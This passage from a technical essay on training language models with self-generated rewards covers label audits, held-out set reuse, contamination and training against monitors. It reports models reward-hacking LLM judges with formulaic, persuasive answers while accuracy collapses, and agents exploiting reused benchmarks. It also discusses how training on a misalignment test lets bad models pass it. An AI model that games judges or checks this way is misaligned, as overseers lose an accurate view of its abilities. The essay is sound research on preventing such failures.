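They then continued training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic, and the model repeated the final answer over and over or declared it "the only logical conclusion". In one example, Danny's order costs \$15 and he needs to reach \$18 for free delivery, so he must spend \$3 more. The model announced the answer 12 before calculating anything, gave the total as \$18, and finished with 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. Rentschler and Roberts compare the judge's weakness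 to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever they are asked.

Using a panel of judges made the reward curve smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found templates that most of the judges accepted. The panel consisted of the model being trained and frozen copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo, and the reward averaged their four log-probabilities. With this average, one firm objection lowers the reward sharply. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.95 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average corresponds to a probability of about 0.30.

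*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation for such failures. Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K to satisfy its own judgment, using a format that suppressed reasoning and so kept accuracy low. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. A panel of judges from three model families, which accepted an answer only if all three did, passed 44 percent of wrong answers before this training and 55 percent after. If every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks, making wrong answers more plausible raises every judge's score for them. Adding judges then helps much less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

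Zhou also found a fix that needs no labels. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, it accepted 1.2 percent of wrong answers instead of 71.9 percent. But this only works if the judge can solve the problems, and here it could solve about 93 percent of those where the answer under review was wrong. Someone still has to supply the answer to problems that neither model can solve.

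### Why one prompt in a hundred might be enough

Rentschler and Roberts added the correct answer to the judge's prompt on a small share of the training problems. The question and the form of the reward stayed the same, but on those problems the judge only had to compare two numbers. Accuracy remained stable through the longer training when 10 percent of prompts included the answer. With 1 percent, it declined slightly but did not collapse.

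The model writing the solution doesn't see which problems carry an answer, so the labelled ones work like random tax audits. A persuasive template has to earn more on the unlabelled problems than it loses on the labelled ones. Here is an invented case, in which a judge shown the true answer gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for a right solution and 0.01 for a wrong one:

| | Ordinary solution | Persuasive template |
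|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Judge's "Yes" without the true answer | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Reward without the true answer | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Average reward with the true answer | −0.47 | −3.23 |

The template raises the reward by about 0.095 on an unlabelled problem and lowers it by about 2.76 on a labelled one, so it no longer raises the average reward once 3.3 percent of the problems have labels. If the judge already gave ordinary solutions a "Yes" probability of 0.97, the template's gain on unlabelled problems would be smaller, and labelling 0.7 percent would be enough.

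Most of this effect comes from the logarithm, which penalizes a confident "No" very heavily. If the reward were the probability itself, the first case would need labels on 13 percent of the problems. Rentschler and Roberts also subtract the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. Dividing, as standard GRPO does, would shrink the large differences on labelled problems.

The direction of the updates may help too. Wilson and colleagues flipped some of the correct rewards in a batch and measured the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Flipping 20 percent of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1, while flipping the same share by a rule based on response length reduced it to 0.29. A persuasive phrase that works on every problem is a shared error, like the length-based flips. But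 the corrections from labelled problems also share a direction, so a few of these problems per update can add up over many updates. At 96 prompts per update, 1 percent is about one labelled problem per update.

Rentschler and Roberts themselves suggest that the labelled examples anchor the judge's notion of correctness. That could happen only indirectly, because the update changes how likely the model is to write each solution but doesn't train its verdicts. The audit explanation seems simpler, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

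The number of labels is also uncertain. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so 1 percent would be about 75. The longer runs must have gone through the set more than once, and Rentschler and Roberts don't say whether the same problems were labeled each time. If they labeled different problems on each pass, the total was higher. The problems were also easy for the model, which had passed 90 percent accuracy before the collapse.

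### What the labels could do alone

The most important missing comparison is a run on the labelled problems with no self-generated reward. Without it, we can't tell whether a few labels kept the self-grading from failing or would have produced most of the improvement themselves.

That second possibility is realistic. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of a single labelled problem. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, the same as with a set of 1,209 problems that included it. Nearly every other problem they tried this way gave a gain of about 30 points or more. One of the problems they used, about wind pressure on a sail, had a slightly wrong stored answer of 12.8, when the exact value rounds to 12.7. Part of the gain from such training comes from learning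 the answer format, so the label helped the model use abilities it already had rather than teaching it mathematics. Much of what a self-generated reward achieves comes about in the same way.

In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison directly with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, measuring average accuracy on six sets of competition problems. The starting model scored 19.0 percent.

| Training problems | Average accuracy |
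|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled, best of four self-generated rewards | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, simply mixed | 39.2–40.0% |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, chosen by TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 labelled | 43.1% |

Training on 1,000 labelled problems worked better than training on 45,000 unlabelled ones, and simply adding unlabelled problems to the labelled ones gained at most 0.6 points. The unlabelled problems became useful only when the labels were used to decide which votes to trust. For each problem, TraPO tracks the share of answers that match the label, or the vote if there is no label, as training proceeds. It uses an unlabelled problem if its curve resembles the average curve of the labelled ones. This gained 3.2 points over training on the labelled problems alone, nearly as much as labelling the other 3,000 problems would have.

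Several of the same researchers argue in *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) that this filter is too strict, because it finds only about 12.3 percent of the reliable unlabelled problems. Individual curves fluctuate even when the vote is right. Their replacement compares the model's internal activations on an unlabelled answer with those on right and wrong labelled answers, and they report a gain of 4.1 points over the strongest earlier method.

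### Choosing which problems to label

All these methods assume that the labelled problems have already been chosen. A developer who is still buying labels can also choose which problems to label, and *DE-Venus* (2026) makes data selection the first stage of training with scarce labels. The fullest test of this choice is in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, by a team mostly at the Chinese company Meituan, which trained three Qwen3 base models on DAPO with the majority-vote reward. Masking every wrong vote had prevented the collapse, but that requires a known answer for every problem, so the team asked which corrections matter most.

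Their measure is the corrective advantage gap, or CAG. (It has nothing to do with the gap between reward and accuracy.) For one problem, it compares the weights $\tilde A$ that the vote gives the sampled answers with the weights $A$ that the true answer would give them:

$$\text{CAG} = \lVert A - \tilde A \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{G}(A_j-\tilde A_j)^2}.$$

In one of the team's examples, four players have won 14 games between them, and the question is how many games one of them lost. The true answer is 6. Of eight samples, two answered 3, two answered 4, one answered 10, one answered 6 and two gave no answer. The vote tied between 3 and 4, and the tie-break chose 3. The two samples that answered 3 got weights of 1.73, instead of the −0.38 they would have got if the true answer had been used. The one correct sample got −0.58 instead of 2.65. The CAG for this example is 4.41.

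When the vote is wrong and at least one sample is right, the definition reduces to a short formula. With $m$ votes for the wrong answer and $k$ correct samples out of $G$,

$$\text{CAG}^2 = 2G\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{m\,k}{(G-m)(G-k)}}\right).$$

Applied to the earlier question with eight samples, it shows what a label is worth in different situations:

| Eight samples | True answer | CAG |
|---|---|---|
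| five 12, two 15, one 9 | 12 | 0 |
| five 12, two 15, one 9 | 15 | 5.28 |
| five 12, two 15, one 9 | 20 | 2.83 |
| four 12, four 15, tie broken towards 12 | 15 | 5.66 |
| eight 12 | 15 | 0 |

A label helps most when a wrong majority is suppressing a large correct minority. In the third row, no sample is correct, so the label can only cancel a harmful update. In the last row, the samples are unanimous and the label has no effect. Labels therefore have to enter the reward before the model settles on an answer, just as an alarm has to go off before then.

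Nobody can calculate CAG without already knowing the true answer, so the team trained two small classifiers to predict it. Their method, called CARE, treats each batch of 64 problems as follows:

1. The model samples eight answers to each problem. The classifiers receive the spread of the answers, their lengths and some of the model's internal activations.
2. The first classifier estimates the chance that each vote is right. CARE keeps the most reliable quarter of the votes (a tenth for the smallest model) and reduces their weight according to the remaining doubt.
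3. For the other problems, the second classifier predicts how many of the minority answers are correct. This gives an expected CAG. CARE requests true answers for the problems with the highest values, up to 20 percent of the batch.
4. CARE drops the remaining problems from the update. The new labels then help train both classifiers.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Reward during training | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
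|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Vote only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Vote, with 20% labelled at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Vote, with the 20% highest in true CAG labelled | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE, with 20% labelled | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All labelled | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

On logic puzzles the differences were much larger. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 29.6 percent with random labels, 85.3 percent with CARE and 90.2 percent with every label.

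CARE even did better than choosing labels by their true CAG, which suggests that label choice explains only part of its success. The run using true CAG kept every remaining vote, including wrong ones, while CARE discarded more than half of each batch. Random selection and the other simple methods all did better when the team trained on the labelled fifth alone than when it included the votes. So the labels were useful, but the votes did enough harm to hide their benefit.

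The form of the reward is one likely reason that a random 20 percent failed here when 1 percent nearly sufficed for Rentschler and Roberts. Suppose a healthy vote-trained model has a mean reward of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.4, while a collapsed one gives the same answer to everything, for a reward of 1 and an accuracy of about 0. If a share $q$ of the problems have labels, the healthy model gets an average reward of $0.6 - 0.2q$ and the collapsed one gets $1-q$. The collapsed model has the higher reward until half the problems are labelled. This reward has no logarithm to make the penalty for a few failed audits very large. The DAPO problems are also much harder than those in GSM8K, so more of the votes are wrong.

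CARE adds little computing. Training the 4-billion-parameter model took 22.2 hours, compared with 20.5 for training on random labels alone and 28.7 with every label. Supplying the answers by hand would be a larger burden. Two passes through DAPO at 20 percent require about 7,000 answers, some for the same problem twice. The experiment took them from an existing answer key. Without one, people would have to solve about 13 competition problems during each of about 540 training steps.

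### Dividing 174 labels

Few developers who train on self-generated rewards can obtain 7,000 labels. Shafayat and colleagues held out 174 problems from DAPO, and the labels for those problems might have had other uses.

With all 174 used for watching, the developer can catch the collapse and save a checkpoint near the peak, but cannot raise the peak.

Putting all 174 labelled problems into the reward might raise the peak, but mixing them in with the unlabelled ones looks unpromising. At 16 problems per update, only about one update in six would include a labelled problem. Repeating the labelled problems so that every update contains one would bring their share to 6 percent, still far below the half in the calculation above. Training on the 174 alone may well be better. Any of these options would leave the developer with no labels to check whether it worked.

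The table shows some splits, with eight answers per held-out problem, one labelled problem in every update, and the variances assumed earlier.

| Labels in the reward | Labels held out | Error of one accuracy | Error of a difference, same problems | Uses of each reward label in 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 | 2.8 points | 1.3 points | – |
| 50 | 124 | 3.3 points | 1.6 points | 20 |
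| 87 | 87 | 3.9 points | 1.9 points | 11 |
| 124 | 50 | 5.2 points | 2.4 points | 8 |
| 174 | 0 | no measurement | no measurement | 6 |

If the developer halves the held-out set to 87 problems and samples 16 answers to each, the error of a difference returns to 1.3 points and the check still generates 1,392 answers. The drawback is that the smaller set is less likely to include the kind of problem on which the model is getting worse.

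Text classification offers some evidence for splitting known answers between training and checking. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) studied methods that train on cheap, noisy labels and use a few clean ones to choose settings and decide when to stop. Without clean labels for those decisions, the methods barely improved on the noisy labels. The benefit of adding clean labels usually levelled off at around 30 per class. Once there were 10 to 20 per class, training directly on the clean labels worked better in most of the classification tasks, but with fewer than five, using them for checking worked better.

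Zhu and colleagues measured all their results on separate test sets of between 500 and 23,000 labelled items. Their results seem to strongly support putting every label into training, but a developer who did this with only 174 labels would have no such test set to check whether the model had improved.

None of these studies splits so few labelled problems between reward and checking in a vote-trained run, so any recommendation is partly a guess. An even split is a sensible start. The developer can train one copy on 87 labelled problems alone and another on the same problems plus the votes, then compare both on the other 87. If adding the votes doesn't improve accuracy, as with the simple mixtures in *TraPO*, there is no reason to risk a collapse. The held-out set is too small to detect a half-point difference, but a gain that small is hardly worth the risk.

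### A perfect score on the labelled problems

The split is necessary because labels used in the reward can't also serve as a check. After training, accuracy on those problems no longer shows how the model does on others.

Suppose a model has learned the answers to all 87 labelled problems and answers 1 to everything else. It earns the full reward on the labelled problems because its answers are right, and on the rest because its samples agree. The mean training reward is 1 and accuracy on the labelled problems is 100 percent, while accuracy on new problems is close to zero. No published run has ended exactly like this, but the combined reward does not penalise it. The audits work only while the model can't tell which problems are labelled, and repeating a few labelled problems many times gives it a chance to learn them.

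The one-example runs show that accuracy measured against a label used in training can reveal little, even when nothing goes wrong. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on the single training problem approached 100 percent before step 100, and it did not reflect two later changes. With one of their examples, average test accuracy rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Late in training, the model's reasoning on the training problem also turned into multilingual gibberish, while its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

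A labelled problem gives one valid measurement of accuracy, when the model first answers it and its label has not yet affected any update. If the 174 labelled problems were spread evenly over one pass through DAPO, about eight new ones would appear every 50 steps. Even with 32 answers to each, the accuracy estimate would have an error of about 12 points, so it could reveal a complete collapse but not a gradual decline.

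Active selection makes even that first measurement unreliable. CARE requests labels for problems where its classifiers predict that the vote is wrong, so the model's accuracy on those problems will be far below its general accuracy and will change whenever the classifiers select differently. The held-out problems therefore have to be a random sample, set aside before anyone chooses which of the others to label.

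## How a held-out set loses its value through reuse

Problems that never enter the reward can still shape the model, because developers act on the scores. Every decision based on a held-out score favours models that happen to do well on those particular problems. A *leak* is any route by which held-out problems influence the model.

In the narrowest case, developers use the held-out score only to choose which checkpoint to keep. They reuse the set more broadly when they also choose settings with it. Someone who tries five learning rates and keeps the best has used the same problems to choose between runs as well as within them. If the developer responds to an alarm by changing the reward or the KL penalty and restarting, the held-out results also shape the next run. Informal decisions count too, such as dropping a method that looked weak or rewording the prompt. Wahi points out that even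 an average score leaks information if it repeatedly influences selection or stopping. The problems may also have leaked before the run began, if they were in the model's pretraining data.

The leak can be much larger when a language model proposes the changes and can see what it will be tested on. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that leading models searching for better programs exploited a reused benchmark without being asked to.

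### The best of twenty checkpoints

Choosing one of 20 checkpoints has 20 possible outcomes, so it reveals at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of information about the held-out problems. Even this small amount can distort the reported score a lot.

Suppose all 20 checkpoints are equally good and their measured accuracies have independent errors of 3.7 points, the standard error for 174 problems answered once. The largest of 20 such errors averages 1.87 standard errors, so the best checkpoint will look

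$$1.87 \times 3.7 \approx 6.9 \text{ points}$$

better than it is. A model with a true accuracy of 40 percent would go into the paper at about 47.

Assuming independence overstates the excess when every checkpoint answers the same problems, because chance differences between their scores then come only from luck in individual answers. With the variances assumed earlier, that luck has a standard deviation of 2.6 points per checkpoint, and the excess falls to about 4.9 points. Having the chosen checkpoint answer the problems again and reporting the new score removes this part of the error with little extra compute. This fails if training happened to help more on these problems than on others, because that advantage remains on a second attempt.

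The choice itself can be sound even when the score isn't. If the checkpoints are equally good, picking the wrong one costs nothing. If they differ widely, noise rarely changes which one wins. Let the true accuracies be normally distributed with a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Then, for 20 checkpoints,

$$\text{excess in the score} = \frac{1.87\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}, \qquad \text{accuracy lost} = 1.87\left(\tau - \frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}\right).$$

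The accuracy lost is the average distance between the chosen checkpoint and the truly best one. With $\sigma$ at 3.7 points:

| Spread of true accuracy, $\tau$ | Excess in the reported score | Accuracy lost by the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 6.9 points | 0 points |
| 3.7 points | 4.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 points | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |

The loss never rises much above 2 points, whatever the spread. A developer can therefore trust the stopping step chosen with a small set much more than the score that set gives for it. Apicella and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers trained with the standard loss. The 95th-percentile shortfall after a full run was 1.8 percent, compared with 10.4 percent on much smaller tabular datasets.

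All of this assumes that the errors are random, but selection does more harm when a candidate exploits a fault in the check. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes a genomics task in which language-model agents could reach the top score on a small synthetic test without doing equally well on the full benchmark. The researchers drew $N$ solutions from a pool and kept the one that scored best on the small test. In one pool, the winner's benchmark score fell as $N$ grew, because a larger draw was more likely to include a solution that did well only on the small test. In a pool with no such solutions, the benchmark score rose and then levelled off. Nothing was learning from the small test here, so selection alone caused the decline.

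### How much a developer learns from each look

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) observe in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that if earlier results fit into $k$ bits, they can lead to at most $2^k$ different next steps. If each possible next step gives a misleading result with probability at most $\beta$, the whole procedure gives one with probability at most $2^k\beta$.

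Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give the version for accuracy. Let the developer end up with one of $m$ possible models, each of them determined without the held-out set. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, every one of the $m$ has a held-out accuracy within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy, where $n$ is the number of held-out problems. Here is the result for 174 problems and 95 percent confidence.

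| How the developer uses the set | Possible outcomes | Bits | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| tests one model once | 1 | 0 | 10 points |
| keeps one of 20 checkpoints | 20 | 4.3 | 14 points |
| learns only when the alarm went off in each of five runs | $21^5$, about 4 million | 22 | 23 points |
| reads 20 exact scores and reacts to each | $175^{20}$ | 149 | 55 points |

These are worst cases, and typical errors are far smaller, but the table shows how information about the held-out set leaks out. Each exact score on 174 problems can take 175 values and so carries up to 7.5 bits, while an alarm that can go off only once in 20 checks carries at most 4.4 bits over the whole run. Picking the best of 20 models instead of testing just one adds only 4 points to the guaranteed error bound, whereas reacting to every score makes the bound too loose to be useful.

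### Sixty-three percent accuracy from noise

Dwork and colleagues built a case in which reuse seriously damages a held-out set's value. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random numbers as its variables and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier can be right more than half the time.

Their imaginary analyst follows an ordinary procedure. The analyst measures how each variable correlates with the label in the training set and in the held-out set, and keeps the variables whose two correlations have the same sign and a strength of at least 0.01, the typical size of a chance correlation here. The analyst then adds up the 500 most strongly correlated variables, flipping the sign of those that correlate negatively, and predicts the label from the sign of the total. The reported accuracy was over 63 percent on both sets and 50 percent on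 fresh data.

About 5 percent of the variables, or 500, pass the filter by luck. Their correlations in the held-out set average about 0.015, so together they push the total $500 \times 0.015 \approx 7.6$ towards the right label. The total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{500} \approx 22.4$, so this push is 0.34 standard deviations and gives the right sign 63 percent of the time. The held-out set was large, but the analyst had used it to test 10,000 variables. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, compares the danger to a cartoon about jelly beans, in which testing enough colours for a link with acne eventually produces one.

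### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the held-out set. The analyst may ask for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of examples a classifier gets right. Thresholdout starts with a threshold $T$, an amount of noise $\sigma$ and a budget $B$, and works as follows:

1. It adds random noise to $T$.
2. For each question, it computes the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
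3. It compares the difference between them with the noisy threshold, adding fresh noise to the comparison. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training average, and the analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-out average plus noise, takes 1 off the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it answers no more questions.

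The noise hides the contribution of any single held-out example, a property called differential privacy. With a threshold of 0.04 and noise of about 0.01, the analyst in the coin-toss example no longer overfitted, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables carried a weak signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them count against the budget.

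The guarantee doesn't cover a small held-out set, though. For 20 questions, a budget of 1, a tolerance of 5 points and 95 percent confidence, the theorem requires about 4.5 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues say that the constants in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used weaker settings than the proof needs. Such settings may work well, but the evidence for them is experimental.

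Self-generated rewards also make Thresholdout harder to use, because it needs the true average accuracy on the training problems, which have no trusted answers. Substituting the vote reward would use the budget on the ordinary gap between reward and accuracy. Dwork and colleagues note that any other first guess will do, so a developer could supply the last accuracy the algorithm released. The algorithm would then repeat that figure until accuracy had clearly changed. A steadily improving run would still use up the budget, perhaps before the decline the check was meant to detect.

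### Image benchmarks and Kaggle competitions

Researchers have reused some test sets for years without the damage this theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

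Recht and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell on the new test sets because the new images were slightly harder, rather than because a decade of reuse had led to overfitting. If reuse were the cause, the later models should have lost the most accuracy, because their designers had seen the most earlier results, but they lost the least. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, while a much older method fell from 85.6 to 73.1 percent. Each point gained on the old test set came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

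Kaggle, which runs machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner comparison. Entrants see their scores on a public part of the test set throughout a competition, but a private part decides the winner. In most competitions the split is random, so neither part is harder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little sign of overfitting. Even among the top entries, any effect was usually below one percentage point of accuracy.

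Results from automated searches for good settings are less reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found such overfitting in about 40 percent of the searches it examined.

Bertran and colleagues suggest that reuse usually does little harm because good solutions have short descriptions. A strategy that can be specified in a few words can't contain much about individual test items. They had AI agents develop models on eight datasets, compressed each strategy into a 32-token prompt, and gave it to a fresh agent that had never seen the validation set. The fresh agent largely matched the original performance. In one case, a recipe with about 30 unusual choices survived compression to 16 tokens.

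The same agents could overfit when the researchers gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. Their validation result was then more than 10 percent better than their held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Those gains disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce them from a short prompt.

### Why a self-rewarded run may be less forgiving

Size is the clearest difference. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that machine-learning test sets typically have at least 10,000 items. The exceptions in the Kaggle data included competitions with only 400 and 209 items in the public part, both more than 174.

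The reward may also affect how much value a held-out set loses through reuse. Kaggle entrants trained on correct labels, so the public score only helped them choose among models that were already learning the right thing. In a vote-trained run, the held-out problems may be the only source of correct answers. If every setting in a search eventually leads to collapse, the search will favour whichever run had the luckiest measurements before it failed. This is a reason for caution, though I know of no study that measures the effect for self-generated rewards.

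Automation also multiplies the number of decisions based on the same held-out set. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds, and tested every change on the same 2,000 or 10,000 examples. When they checked the accepted changes on separate data, up to 20.7 percent of those accepted under the rules they compared were not real improvements. With their own stricter method, REUSE, the figure was zero.

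Yet REUSE ended within 0.04 points of the best competing method's final accuracy, so the false improvements seem to have done little lasting damage. Those classifiers, like the Kaggle entries, trained on correct labels. For a single vote-trained run with 20 checks, sampling error is a bigger worry than reuse. Reuse becomes more of a concern when a developer restarts dozens of times and chooses each new training recipe by its score on the same small set.

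### Problems the model has already seen

A held-out set can be compromised even when the developer follows every rule about reuse. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 percent of each problem's text and asked them to continue. The table shows how often a model reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
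|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems correctly when given only part of each problem's text. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the model, it answered 2 percent correctly. This gap is hard to explain unless the training text included the older problems and, often, their solutions.

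Wu and colleagues then trained models with rewards that carried no information. On MATH-500, a reward decided by coin toss noticeably raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as did a reward for matching wrong majority answers. Neither helped Llama much, and some runs made it worse. For comparison, they wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, trained on 700 of them and held back 300. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly ruined it.

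One proposed explanation for the gains from random rewards is based on how GRPO limits each update, which here can change a token's probability to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit takes effect, so the token's probability drifts upward under random updates. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random increases and decreases roughly cancel. Memorised answers consist of tokens that are already likely, so even a random reward can strengthen them.

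The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of memorisation. The generated problems are long calculations with decimal answers, unlike most of MATH-500, and their reward gave partial credit for near misses. Much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 also came from the model adapting to the prompt format. Still, the completion test alone is strong evidence of contamination, and Wu and colleagues report similar memorisation in the newer Qwen3 models. Memorisation is therefore another possible reason why scores on AIME 2024 and AMC rose in He and colleagues' experiment, even though every training label was wrong.

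Contamination also makes a held-out check less sensitive. Suppose a model has memorised half the held-out problems and keeps getting 95 percent of them right, while its accuracy on the other half falls from 40 to 30 percent. Its average accuracy falls only from 67.5 to 62.5 percent, so a ten-point loss on the problems it hasn't memorised shows up as a five-point loss overall. A total collapse would still be obvious, because a model that answers 1 to everything has stopped giving the memorised answers too. Contamination doesn't explain the DAPO collapse, because Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy peak at about the same step on AIME 2025 as on the older exams, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B can't complete AIME 2025 from memory.

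### Fresh problems and fewer looks

Before relying on public problems, a developer can run the completion test on them, which takes one short generation per problem. DAPO comes mostly from a public website, so holding out 1 percent of it does not make those problems new to the model. Replacements can come from recent exams, which have few problems, or from a generator, which can produce unlimited problems but covers only a narrow skill. It is better to change the set between runs than during one, so that all checkpoints from a run can be compared on the same problems.

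A second set that nobody consults until the final model is chosen gives an unbiased score, however often the first set was used. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) recommends calculating the size of each set separately before the run, from the variance of the starting model's results and the loss the developer will tolerate. Setting aside 50 of 174 labels would be enough to rule out a collapse but not to confirm a small gain. If the developer sees the second set's score and goes back to tuning, that set becomes another monitoring set. Wahi adds that new problems don't help against a faulty grader, and that a second, independent way of scoring is needed instead.

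The other measure is to learn less from each test. In another experiment by Bertran and colleagues, agents that saw only whether each new model had beaten the best so far did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. With 50 tests, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation items, the guaranteed limit on the error grew from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. With 174 validation items, the same formula gives limits of 13 and 25 points.

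REUSE also returns only the decision to accept or reject. It divides the permitted chance of error, $\alpha$, over every history of decisions that could have led to the present test. With one candidate per round, the share for round $t$ after $p$ acceptances is

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\binom{t-1}{p}}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 5 percent and half of this share goes to testing whether the new model is better, a first-round candidate that solves every problem the old model solves must also solve at least 8 that the old model doesn't. In round 20, after five acceptances, it must solve 33 more than the old model, or 19 percent of a 174-problem set. A small set can therefore support a few decisions about large improvements, but not a long series of decisions about small ones.

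For a single run, a script can hold the trusted answers and report only whether the alarm has gone off. It can save the full accuracy curve for the developer to read after the run ends and they have chosen a checkpoint.

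## Rejecting a run on a check compared with training on it

When a held-out check raises an alarm, the developer can discard the run and start another, or add the check to the reward and train the model to pass it. Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that these are very different, even though both make the final model more likely to pass. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay about which checks to train on and which to save for evaluation, discusses his argument. MacDermott was writing about tests for misaligned models, whose aims differ from what their developers intended, but the arithmetic applies to any check.

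### Fifty percent or ten

Suppose a laboratory has a long list of training ideas, and 10 percent of them produce good models. It has a test that 90 percent of good models pass and 90 percent of bad models fail. Out of 100 ideas, 9 of the 10 good models and 9 of the 90 bad ones pass. If the laboratory draws ideas at random and discards every model that fails, the first model to pass has a 50 percent chance of being good. It takes 5.6 runs on average to get a model that passes.

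The laboratory could instead penalise failure during training. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, so any bad model that fails it could pass after a small change to its parameters. Training then makes that change, and nearly every model passes, good or bad. A passing model is good 10 percent of the time, the same as with no test. The 50 percent figure follows from the assumptions, but the 10 percent figure is a guess about what training would do, since the penalty might also push some models towards being good.

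Rejecting models that fail a test helps little when good models are rare and the test is weak. If 1 percent of models are good, and good models are only twice as likely as bad ones to pass, a model that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being good. Passing seven such tests would raise that chance to 56 percent, but only if the tests' errors were independent.

### Ideas that fail together

The calculation assumes that each draw is independent of the others and that the laboratory does not use earlier scores to choose what to try next.

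The ideas are probably not independent, because ideas from one research group tend to rest on the same beliefs. In the extreme case, there is a 10 percent chance that every idea works and a 90 percent chance that none does. The first run is still good 10 percent of the time. The table shows how far to trust a pass after a given number of failed runs.

| First pass comes on | Chance it is good, independent ideas | Chance it is good, ideas that all work or all fail |
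|---|---|---|
| the first run | 50% | 50% |
| the second run | 50% | 10% |
| the third run | 50% | 1.2% |

In the right-hand column, each failure is evidence that nothing on the list works, so a later pass is probably a false pass. A laboratory that keeps drawing ideas until one passes ends up with a good model 10 percent of the time, no better than MacDermott's estimate for training on the test. Real ideas fall somewhere between the two columns, which is a reason to report how many runs failed before one passed.

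### When training on the test wins

MacDermott's comparison also assumes that penalising failure produces no more good models than before. The general rule, which holds for any way of training, is

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}.$$

The odds that a passing model is good equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a good model is to pass than a bad one. In the first example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, so a passing model has even odds of being good. Training on the test usually lowers the ratio but can also raise the odds before the test, so whether a passing model becomes more likely to be good depends on the product of the two.

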